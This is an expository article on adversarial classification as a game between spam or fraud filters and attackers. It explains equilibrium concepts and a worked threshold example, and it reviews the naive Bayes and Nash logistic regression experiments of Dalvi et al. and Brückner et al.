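# Adversarial classification as a game: one-shot and repeated play, with known and unknown payoffs

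## The game between a classifier and the people who try to get past it

Adversarial classification is the part of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs come from people who want a particular answer. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or fraudulent and honest payments. Engineers normally fit the rule to labelled past examples and assume that future cases will come from the same source. Spammers break that assumption by rewording messages until they get through. Card fraudsters break it by choosing the amount of each charge, the daily total and the type of business so as not to trigger the card company's alarms, as *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) points out.

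How often the classifier errs therefore depends on the choices of two parties, each of which takes the other into account. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and researchers have applied it to this one since *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions, most of all on whether each side knows what the other stands to gain and whether the two sides meet once or many times.

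### Players, moves and payoffs

The learner, also called the "defender" in security research, is the player who chooses the classifier. For spam, the learner is an email provider, and its possible moves are the filters it could deploy. Its payoff falls each time the filter blocks a legitimate message (a false alarm) or lets spam through (a missed detection). One mistake may be much worse for the provider than the other. Brückner and colleagues note that losing genuine mail can threaten a provider's business, whereas missed spam mostly adds processing and storage costs. In the simplest models, both mistakes count equally, and the learner's payoff is the share of cases it classifies correctly.

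The attacker is the player who alters inputs to get a favourable classification. A spammer can change a message's wording, links or layout, and gains something when the message arrives. But alterations take money or effort, and they can also spoil the message. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of spam that links to malware. Removing the link would make the message look innocent, but it would no longer serve the spammer's purpose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) centres its model on this trade-off between escaping detection and keeping the attack effective.

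Hardt and colleagues write the payoff of the person whom the rule classifies as

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where x stands for the true features of the case, x′ for the features after alteration, f(x′) for the verdict (+1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection) and c for the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rational person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. That limit is the manipulation budget: how far someone will move an input before the cost exceeds the gain. Their formulation has lasted; *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still states the game with the same payoffs.

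Ordinary people also game classifiers. Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that considers the number of books in a pupil's home in admissions, because it has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do better. Parents can respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads. When many people act this way, including honest and deserving ones, researchers speak of strategic agents instead of a single attacker. They usually assume that the alteration doesn't change the true outcome, as with the unread books. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that this assumption is often too restrictive, because the same actions that raise a score can also improve the outcome the score is meant to predict. The assumption looks safe enough for spam, since a reworded advertisement is still spam.

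In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, so both players can do well or badly together. Spam is not zero-sum in money. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The harm, roughly $100 for each dollar of revenue, was a by-product of spamming rather than its aim. School admissions are even further from zero-sum, since the school and a good applicant both want the applicant to get in.

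A learner who assumes the game is zero-sum does not need to find out what the attacker wants, because the attacker's payoffs are then the learner's own with the sign reversed. Brückner and colleagues think this simplification is often not worth making, because a learner who prepares for an enemy bent on maximum damage will often be too pessimistic. A fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, for example, does not have aims exactly opposite to the provider's.

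### Three kinds of knowledge

Papers in this field often state that the players have "complete" or "full" information. The phrase can cover knowledge of the payoffs, the possible moves and, for the attacker, the classifier. A model can assume one of these kinds of knowledge without another, so they should be distinguished.

Knowing the other player's payoffs means knowing what they gain and what their actions cost them. A provider would need to know how much the spammer earns from a delivered message and how much it costs to reword one. Knowing the possible moves means knowing what the spammer can technically do, such as whether they can forge a sender's address or generate a thousand variants of one text. An attacker who knows the classifier sees the deployed rule before choosing an alteration.

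In game theory, complete information means that players know each other's payoffs and possible moves, but not necessarily which moves the others choose. Brückner and colleagues use the term in this sense. Their players know each other's cost functions and options but choose at the same time, so the spammer has not seen the filter. Dalvi and colleagues use "complete information" more broadly, so that the attacker also knows the learned classifier itself. In the "full information game" of Hardt and colleagues, the second player also sees the published rule.

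Whether the learner knows the agents' payoffs is a separate question from whether the agents know the learner's rule. A provider might estimate the economics of spam quite well and still keep its filter secret, while a lender could publish its scoring formula and have little idea what it costs any given applicant to raise a score. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, treats the two separately. In most of this work, the learner knows the agents' values and costs and lacks only their original, unaltered features. Podimata remarks that in reality agents seldom have full information about the rule.

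A learner can be unsure which cases are good and still know the payoffs. In a second version of their game, Hardt and colleagues let the learner know only the cost function, so it has to estimate from labelled examples which cases are good. It still knows the payoffs in the sense that matters for the game, because it can predict how far people will go to change a verdict.

### Who moves when, and what counts as a solution

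In a one-shot game, each player makes one choice. The players may choose simultaneously, meaning that neither sees the other's choice in time to use it. Alternatively, one player, called the leader, may commit first, and the other, called the follower, then responds. In a repeated game, they play many rounds, and each can base choices on what happened earlier.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The Nash equilibrium is the standard solution for simultaneous play.

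*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a small example of such an equilibrium. An intruder decides whether to attack a network, and its owner decides whether to monitor it, which uses resources. If the owner always monitors, the intruder stays away. Monitoring is then a waste, so the owner stops, and the intruder comes back. No pair of definite choices is stable. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses at random with set probabilities. Suppose that the intruder gains 3 from an undetected attack, loses 1 from a detected one, and gets 0 from staying away. If the owner monitors three quarters of the time, the intruder's expected payoff from attacking is 3 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0, so the intruder has no reason to prefer either choice.

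In that calculation, the right monitoring rate depends only on the intruder's payoffs, not on the owner's losses. An owner who does not know those payoffs therefore cannot work out its own equilibrium strategy. This is the basic reason why knowing the payoffs matters so much to a defender.

For leader-follower play, the corresponding solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to the strategy that serves it best, given that the follower will best-respond. The learner is normally the leader. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) justifies this order on the grounds that the email filter is already running when the spammer starts to edit. Brückner and colleagues argue that the model gives the spammer too much information, since neither email providers nor card companies publish full descriptions of their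 defences. The choice between the two models depends on whether the attacker can observe the learner's strategy, rather than on the order of events in time. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) uses this criterion, applying Stackelberg if the attacker observes the strategy and reacts to it, and Nash if the attacker lacks perfect information about it. In that paper's game the choice makes little difference, because the learner's strategy has the same worst-case-optimal form under both.

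*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies repeated play in which the learner doesn't know the agents' payoffs. Such a learner cannot compute an equilibrium, but it can deploy a rule, see what people send, and adjust. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Because people would have behaved differently under a different rule, Stackelberg regret calculates the fixed rule's loss from the responses that rule would have provoked.

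Crossing the two assumptions gives four situations.

| | Payoffs known | Payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot** | The learner computes an equilibrium and deploys its side of it. | The learner guards against the worst possible attacker, or weighs the possible attackers by their probability. |
| **Repeated** | The learner can predict each reaction, and both players can make their next move depend on the last. | The learner works out the attacker's responses from earlier rounds, or changes its rule faster than the attacker can follow. |

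Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, sorts security games in general in nearly the same way, as static or dynamic and by whether information is complete or incomplete. The table has no column for knowledge of the classifier, since that knowledge can be present or absent in every cell.

### A threshold and a budget of 2

A very small example is enough to show what knowledge of payoffs is worth. Each case has a score x, spread uniformly between 0 and 10, and is truly good if x is at least 5. The learner sees only the score that reaches it and accepts every case at or above some threshold t. If nobody alters anything, a threshold of 5 makes no mistakes. Now let people raise their scores at a cost of 1 per point, with acceptance worth 2 to them. Their manipulation budget is then 2, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues. The learner knows this and commits first, and the people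 see the threshold before they respond. (Someone exactly 2 points short is indifferent, but such cases have probability zero.)

In Version A, everyone can move, whether good or bad. If the threshold is t, everyone with a true score above t − 2 gets in.

- At t = 5, everyone above 3 gets in. The cases between 3 and 5 are bad, and they make up 2 points of the 10-point range. The error is 20 per cent.
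- At t = 7, everyone above 5 gets in, which is to say all the good cases and none of the bad. The error is zero.

The error for any threshold t between 2 and 10 is |t − 7| / 10. A learner who knows the budget adds it to the old threshold and again classifies perfectly.

The higher threshold burdens the good cases. Someone with a true score of 5.5 was already acceptable but must now raise their score by 1.5 points to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to good cases of gaining acceptance. In the example, it rises from zero at a threshold of 5 to 0.4 points per good case at a threshold of 7. Milli and colleagues prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that the learner's best threshold is never lower than the naive threshold, which it would use if nobody changed their score, and that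 any threshold more accurate than the naive one raises the burden.

In Version B only the bad cases can move. This is closer to spam, where ordinary correspondents do not study the filter before they write to a friend. Good cases now get in only if their true score is at least t, while bad cases still get in from t − 2 upwards. Take any threshold between 5 and 7:

- bad cases accepted: those between t − 2 and 5, or (7 − t) / 10 of the total;
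- good cases rejected: those between 5 and t, or (t − 5) / 10 of the total;
- all errors: (7 − t) / 10 + (t − 5) / 10 = 2 / 10.

The total error is 20 per cent at any threshold from 5 to 7, but the mix of errors changes. At 5 the errors are all bad cases let in, at 6 they are split evenly, and at 7 they are all good cases shut out. The total is higher below 5 or above 7.

A cleverer fixed rule does not help, even one that accepts odd patches of the scale. Suppose that the lowest good score which the rule accepts is 5 + d. It then rejects every good case below that point, which costs d / 10. Bad cases within 2 points below 5 + d can reach it, and this costs a further (2 − d) / 10 whenever d is less than 2. The sum never falls under 20 per cent. (A randomised classifier, which draws its decision from a probability distribution, escapes this argument.)

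In Version A, knowing the budget reduces the error from 20 per cent to zero. In Version B, it doesn't reduce the total number of errors, and a learner who doesn't know the budget could do just as well by leaving the threshold at 5. Knowing the budget becomes useful again if missed spam is worse than blocked mail, because the learner then needs it to find the lowest threshold that no spammer can reach. But how much this knowledge helps depends first on who can move.

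The literature has not settled on one version. Podimata reports that most papers let all agents respond strategically. Dalvi and colleagues let only malicious cases change. Dong and colleagues do the same, arguing that the best spam filter under the other assumption may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also alter their mail to get past it. In the example, a provider that uses the Version A solution when Version B holds blocks all legitimate mail between 5 and 7, which is two fifths of all good mail.

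These results also depend on the learner being able to commit to a threshold. If the two sides choose simultaneously in Version A, every threshold from 6 to 7 belongs to a Nash equilibrium. At 6.5, for instance, everybody between 4.5 and 6.5 moves up to 6.5. This group includes bad cases, which are 5 per cent of the total, and good ones, which are 15 per cent. The learner cannot tell them apart, so it cannot reject the bad cases without also rejecting the good ones, and it leaves the threshold at 6.5. Commitment lets the learner pick 7, the best of these equilibria, and avoid a worse one.

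Version B has no Nash equilibrium in fixed thresholds. Under any threshold below 7, spammers raise their scores just enough to reach it, and a learner who takes those moves as given would raise the threshold slightly. At 7 or above, the spammers give up, and the learner would then prefer to return to 5. The players' best responses therefore cycle, much like those of the intruder and the network owner.

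Researchers have taken five positions on what a defender should do. It can compute a strategy from known payoffs, assume the worst about the attacker, or model its uncertainty as a probability distribution over attackers. If play is repeated, it can also learn the attacker's responses or try to adapt faster than the attacker does. Researchers disagree about whether keeping the classifier secret helps. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, for example, calls it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, then studies how an attacker could find out enough about it anyway. Researchers also disagree about whether a patient attacker can mislead a defender that learns from experience, and about which of these games real attackers play.

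## The first model: one round, with every payoff known

When Dalvi and colleagues wrote their 2004 paper, the standard spam filter used naive Bayes, and spammers had learned to beat it. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described how spammers added common English words and nonsense to their messages because they knew filters weighed words statistically. Engineers rebuilt the filters by hand each time spammers found new tricks, and Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of this work. Existing methods for data that drift over time treated the drift as independent of the filter, but spammers change their mail because of the filter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field of adversarial machine learning to the 2004 paper.

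### What each side wants and knows

The model describes a message by a list of features x, for instance which words it contains. Spam is the positive class (+) and legitimate mail the negative class (−). The attacker turns x into A(x) but can alter only spam. The learner applies a classifier C to whatever arrives, and its expected utility is

U_C = Σ P(x, y) [ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i ].

The outer sum runs over all messages x and true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination before any tampering. u_C is the learner's value for giving that verdict on a message of class y, and V_i is the cost of measuring feature i. Measurement costs matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting a single fact can require staff and expensive equipment. They are close to zero for email, so the experiments leave them out.

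The attacker's expected utility is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) [ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ],

where W is the cost of changing the message. The payoff that Hardt and colleagues later used has the same form. The game is general-sum. In the experiments, the spammer earns 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing otherwise. The learner earns 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each missed spam message, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks.

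The right penalty for blocking a legitimate message depends on what the filter does with blocked mail. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) counted this mistake as 999 times as bad as missing a spam message if the filter deletes blocked mail. They considered a factor of 9 more reasonable if the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, and they counted the two mistakes equally if the filter only flags suspicious mail.

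Dalvi and colleagues make five assumptions:

- Both players know every parameter, meaning all the utilities and costs and also the naive Bayes model that the learner has fitted.
- The attacker believes that the learner is unaware of any attacker, and so prepares to face plain naive Bayes.
- The learner believes that the attacker makes the best possible alterations against plain naive Bayes.
- The training data are clean, so the learner knows what spam looks like before anyone disguises it.
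- Changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

Dalvi and colleagues concede that players are unlikely to know all the parameters in practice, though they think each can make a rough guess. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption standard in game theory but unrealistic in security. Lowd and Meek objected that attackers may not know the filter either. The model depends just as much on its second assumption, that the attacker never considers whether the learner will adapt, even though an attacker who knew the learner's payoffs could work out that it would.

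### The attacker's cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes treats the words in a message as independent once the class is given, so the evidence from each word adds up. Each word has a log-odds value, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The filter adds these values to the starting log odds of spam and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on the learner's utilities. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the odds of spam must exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, they must exceed 500.5 to 1.

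The gap is the amount by which a blocked message's log odds exceed the threshold. The attacker looks for a set of changes that reduces the log odds by at least the gap at the lowest total cost. The attacker either makes each change or doesn't, so this is an integer program, a minimisation problem whose variables can only be whole numbers. If the lowest total cost is less than 20, the value of delivery, the attacker makes the changes. Otherwise the attacker sends the message unchanged.

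Suppose that the gap is 4 and each added letter costs 0.1. The spammer could add "noun" (cost 0.4, reduction 2), "syntax" (cost 0.6, reduction 2) or "workshop" (cost 0.8, reduction 3). "Noun" gives the largest reduction per unit of cost and "workshop" the next largest, but together they cost 1.2 and overshoot the gap. "Noun" and "syntax" close it exactly for 1.0. Adding words in order of reduction per unit of cost can therefore miss the lowest-cost set. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

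Dalvi and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the log odds to whole steps and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller problems. The algorithm takes the words one at a time and records the lowest cost of each possible reduction using only the words considered so far. With "noun" alone, a reduction of 2 costs 0.4 and a reduction of 4 is impossible. Adding "syntax" makes a reduction of 4 possible at a cost of 1.0. When the algorithm reaches "workshop", it adds the cost of that word, 0.8, to the recorded cost of the one remaining step, 0.4. The total of 1.2 is higher than 1.0, so it keeps the earlier solution. The running time grows with the size of the gap multiplied by the number of possible changes, and finer rounding can bring the answer arbitrarily close to the true optimum.

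### The learner's reply

The learner knows this algorithm and can run it too. Tampering alters only one of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses, the probability of seeing a message x′ given that it is spam. Legitimate mail looks the same as before, and the proportion of spam has not changed. The corrected probability is

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

In words, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into x′. The sum includes x′ itself only if the attacker would have sent it unaltered, either because it already passes naive Bayes or because disguising it would not be worthwhile. The learner then chooses the verdict with the higher expected utility, as before, but using the corrected probability.

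Checking every possible original would take far too long, but Dalvi and colleagues prove a theorem that shortens the search. If x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every half-disguised version between the two. For example, if a message contains "noun" and "syntax", the learner can remove "noun" and check whether a spammer starting from that version would have produced the message received. If not, the learner can rule out every original that lacked "noun". In the experiments, summing over only the originals that differ from x′ by a single change was enough, and this gives a lower bound on the full sum. Classifying an email took less than 5 milliseconds on average.

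### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both players on Ling-Spam, a collection Androutsopoulos and colleagues had built from 2,412 messages to a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The tests used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the mail into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

The simulated spammer could alter messages in a different way in each of three scenarios. In the first, it could add up to 20 words, each at a cost of 1. In the second, it could add up to 200 characters, at a cost proportional to the number added. In the third, it could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table gives the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked.

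| Classifier and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, letters paid for | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, letters paid for | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
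| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a penalty of 10, adding words increased the number of spam messages naive Bayes missed from 94 to all 481. The adversary-aware classifier missed only 93, so it completely undid the attack. This is expected, because the spammer had no reason to change the messages that already passed the filter, which left no changes in them for the classifier to detect. Substituting synonyms did less damage, causing naive Bayes to miss 408 messages, but the adversary-aware classifier undid less of it and still missed 164.

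The adversary-aware classifier also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer who can easily disguise a message will hardly ever send it undisguised, so a message that looks like blatant spam is probably a legitimate one that happens to contain words typical of spam. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect, with the same explanation, for a related method tested on different mail.

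The largest utility gains depend on these false alarms, which were very few. By the counts in the table, when spammers add words and the penalty for a false alarm is 1,000, naive Bayes has an average utility of 0.32 per message and the adversary-aware classifier has 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. About three fifths of that difference comes from a single legitimate message. The comparison is more reliable with a penalty of 10. The attack lowers naive Bayes's average from 0.93 to 0.66, and the adversary-aware classifier raises it to 0.94, almost entirely by catching more spam.

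The correction also lets through blatant spam that the spammer could have disguised for less than 20 but sent unaltered. According to the learner's formula, no spammer would ever send such a message, so its corrected probability as spam is zero. In the word-adding scenario, a spammer who altered nothing would do better than the strategic one for whom Dalvi and colleagues designed the filter. The spammer could disguise every message in that scenario, so the 387 spam messages that naive Bayes catches when nobody attacks would all get past the adversary-aware classifier if they arrived unaltered.

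The test could not reveal this weakness because the simulated spammer followed exactly the algorithm that the learner assumed. The results therefore show the value of a correct model of the attacker, but little about the effect of a wrong one. Ling-Spam is also unusual. Androutsopoulos and colleagues admit that its legitimate messages are more topic-specific than most people's, although they include job postings and angry replies. The damage to naive Bayes is less likely to be peculiar to this collection, because it was worse on a second set of 1,431 emails, more than half of them spam, where the average utility of naive Bayes became negative. On a third collection, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that adding one word per message raised the share of missed spam from 19 to 50 per cent. A later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025),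 still lists adding and substituting words among the attacks that can make a filter useless.

### Why one step ahead recovers so much

Version B of the threshold example, in which only bad cases can move, shows where the learner's advantage comes from. If the learner accepts everyone at 5 or above, the bad cases between 3 and 5 raise their scores to exactly 5, because going higher costs money and gains them nothing. A fifth of the population now has a score of exactly 5, and practically none of them are good cases. The learner then rejects a score of exactly 5, accepts everything higher, and makes no mistakes.

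The learner's error falls below 20 per cent, the minimum for fixed rules, only because the attackers have responded to its previous rule. Once they learn that the rule has changed, they aim for 5.01, and the error returns to almost 20 per cent. Attackers who expected the learner to look for a cluster would not form one. In the equilibrium that Dritsoula and colleagues derive, the attackers spread their attacks out to imitate normal behaviour.

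The disguised spam in Ling-Spam clusters in much the same way. A spammer whose payoff falls with each word added starts with the most effective words and stops as soon as the message passes. The altered messages therefore end up just under the threshold and share the same few added words.

Economists call such clusters bunching and find them wherever people know a cutoff. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) describes the usual method, using the example of money launderers who may keep their payments just below an alert threshold. The researcher estimates a smooth curve from cases far from the cutoff, extends it across the cutoff, and counts the excess above it. In Colombian public procurement, the cutoffs for small purchases and for tenders change each year with the minimum wage. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) reports that contracts cluster at the cutoff that applies to the public body concerned,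 and that the estimated cluster disappears when the cutoff from a year earlier or later is used instead. The excess shows how many people manipulated their figures but not which ones. Real clusters also contain honest cases, so a learner who rejected everything at the cutoff would incur a loss that Version B leaves out.

Behavioural economists use level-k models to describe reasoning that stops after a set number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the other players, and a player at any higher level best-responds to players one level below. In these terms, plain naive Bayes is level 0, the spammer who attacks it is level 1, and the adversary-aware learner is level 2. *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013) uses this scheme for defenders and attackers of control systems, partly because it simplifies the calculation. Each player can treat the opponent's strategy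 as a fixed part of the environment and optimise against it.

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard example, a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player says 33 and a level-2 player says 22. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to say 0, yet a player who says 0 to a crowd that averages 50 will lose to one who says 33. Reasoning one level above the other players beats the equilibrium strategy if the player has judged their level correctly, but it can fail badly if not.

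Human players do seem to stop reasoning early. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which people could ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and received a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. The experimenters concluded that the players were a mix of levels 0 to 3, plus some who chose at random. This makes a level-1 attacker plausible, but it doesn't show that a filter would be used against one, because the players were not spammers with money at stake and months to experiment.

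### What happened when play continued

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, using Ling-Spam and the word-adding attack. After each round, the spammer fits a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's labels and disguises the original spam to evade that model. The learner then bases its next adversary-aware filter on the same model.

This analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the attacker always treats the filter as naive Bayes, even after the learner has switched to a different one. Dalvi and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that the fitted model performed about as well as the real filter. But two filters can make the same number of mistakes on different messages. A spammer who knew the actual rule might have noticed that it lets blatant spam through.

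The adversary-aware classifier did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, with the widest margin under the penalty of 1,000. But the two players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values. This happened because of "good" words, which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The spammer adds the best of them, so they become common in spam, and the next model no longer counts them as good. The spammer then switches to other good words. The abandoned words again appear mainly in legitimate mail, so the following model counts them as good, and the spammer returns to them. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) mentions later evidence that frequent retraining weakens good-word attacks. The alternation suggests that this remedy is limited when a filter is trained only on the latest round, because the filter no longer reflects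 what spammers did before.

Retraining does converge under some conditions. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) study a learner who repeatedly refits a model while its users reason at level k about one another, as when job applicants avoid keywords that they expect everyone else to use. They prove that the model converges to a single stable point if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in what users submit and the learner's loss function is well behaved. If the distance to that point halves in each round with level-1 users, it shrinks to an eighth in each round with level-3 users. The end point is the same, so deeper reasoning gains the users nothing in the long run. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer violates the main condition, because a modest change in the word values makes it replace its whole list of added words.

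### Why they did not compute an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues did not start by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which would be impractical to compute. They proved that one exists in a special case, where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number is enormous, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player has.

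In general the task is much harder. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible messages, and a classifier can accept or reject each one, so there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers. Five words already allow 32 messages and more than four billion classifiers. The best general methods that Dalvi and colleagues knew of took time exponential in the number of available choices, which is already this large. Later researchers, including Brückner and colleagues, made equilibria computable by restricting the game.

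Their other objection, which would apply even with unlimited computing power, is that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally. They considered this "highly unrealistic" for spammers, and standard theory gives no guidance when the opponent plays differently. This is a fair criticism, but a version of it applies to their own learner, which also assumes an attacker who optimises perfectly, though against an old filter instead of the current one. When that assumption is wrong, the learner lets blatant spam through.

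Dalvi and colleagues called the paper a first step. They left open when such games have equilibria and whether repeated play converges to them. They also asked how either side should play without knowing the other's parameters, and how a learner could allow for attackers who make mistakes. Their model has a single attacker, whereas a real provider faces many spammers at once, and some attackers may want the filter to block legitimate mail. They did not expect full automation to succeed, because attackers are resourceful and unpredictable, and they suggested letting engineers add new features to the filter between rounds.

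## Equilibrium when payoffs are known

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built beat a spammer who hadn't noticed it, but would lose its advantage against one who had. The strongest argument for solving the game outright is that an equilibrium strategy does not depend on the attacker being naive. However many steps ahead attackers reason, they have no reason to deviate from their own equilibrium strategy.

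### Simultaneous moves

Version B of the threshold example, where only bad cases can move, had no equilibrium in fixed thresholds. Brückner and colleagues avoid this problem by making the payoffs change gradually. Their filter gives each message a score, w·x, which is the sum of the message's features x weighted by w, and treats a positive score as spam. Both players care about how high the score is, not only whether it is positive, so neither gains much by moving a score just past zero.

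The learner's opponent is a single player who stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not. This sender turns each training message x_i into x′_i, without seeing the learner's choice of w. In the variant called Nash logistic regression, the two players minimise these costs:

learner: Σ a_i log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x′_i)) + ρ_L ‖w‖² / 2

sender: Σ b_i log(1 + exp(w·x′_i)) + ρ_S Σ ‖x′_i − x_i‖² / 2n

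The sums run over n messages, and y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learner's first term is large when a score has the wrong sign. The sender's first term is large when a score is high, whether or not the message is spam. The penalty ρ_L discourages large weights, a standard guard against fitting the training data too closely (regularisation), and ρ_S penalises changes to mail. The factors a_i and b_i set how much each message matters to the learner and the sender respectively. They can differ, so the provider's loss need not equal the spammer's gain.

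Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses and penalties are smooth and suitably convex and the possible choices are bounded. It is the only one if, in addition:

- the two players' loss functions have the same curvature at every score, as the logistic losses above do;
- the two penalties are large enough together, for which ρ_L × ρ_S ≥ 1 is sufficient when all messages count equally;
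- either a_i equals b_i for every message, or the cost of altering one message doesn't depend on how the sender alters the others.

The requirement on the penalties means that the learner must keep its weights small if the sender's penalty for altering mail is small. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since a learner whose training mail is a poor guide to future mail should not fit it closely. The bound depends on the sum of the slopes of the two loss functions, which partly cancel for spam, where the players want opposite outcomes, but add up for legitimate mail, which both want delivered. This suggests that extra equilibria come from legitimate mail, because players with a common interest can often settle on any of several arrangements.

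The theorem replaces one from 2009 whose proof was wrong. Kanzow noticed that the earlier proof added two matrices whose eigenvalues all had positive real parts and assumed their sum would have the same property, which isn't true in general.

Uniqueness matters because the players choose separately and may have different equilibria in mind. In Version A of the threshold example, where everyone can move, every threshold from 6 to 7 belongs to an equilibrium under simultaneous play. Suppose the learner expects the equilibrium at 7 and the people expect the one at 6.5. Everyone between 4.5 and 6.5 moves to 6.5, and the learner rejects them. It also rejects those between 6.5 and 7, who saw no need to move. The error is 20 per cent, although the two equilibria have errors of 0 and 5 per cent. Brückner and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can cause arbitrarily large losses for both sides, and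 they consider it rational to play an equilibrium only if it is unique.

In practice their condition is somewhat stricter than necessary. They drew 400 emails at a time and started their algorithms from different random points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the penalties were up to four times smaller than it requires. When the penalties were eight or sixteen times too small, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

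### Tests on four collections of email

Brückner and colleagues tested the equilibrium filters on mail from an email provider, public mailing lists, their own inboxes and TREC 2007, a public spam collection. Each of the four collections held between 75,000 and 170,000 messages, but they trained the filters on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at a time. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are really spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

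The first test used a simulated sender, who either left the mail alone or altered it exactly as in the equilibrium. The table compares ordinary logistic regression, which does not model the sender, with the Nash version.

| Collection | Unaltered mail, ordinary | Unaltered mail, Nash | Altered mail, ordinary | Altered mail, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
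| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private inboxes | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter accepts a loss when nobody attacks in exchange for a gain when somebody does, and the size of that loss varies a great deal. On the provider's mail it loses 0.033 without an attack and gains 0.013 with one, so it is worth using on average only if the attack happens more than about 70 per cent of the time. On the mailing lists it is worth using if the attack happens more than about one time in seven. As in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the simulated attacker behaved exactly as the learner expected.

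In the second test, which had no simulated spammer, the filters trained on old mail and then classified later mail in chronological order, over 20 periods for each collection. The main comparison was with the support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, and Brückner and colleagues also built a Nash version of it. The Nash version was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. It won 57 comparisons and lost 3 against a filter designed for the worst case, in which a spammer may delete up to 25 words from each message. On TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, the methods performed about equally well.

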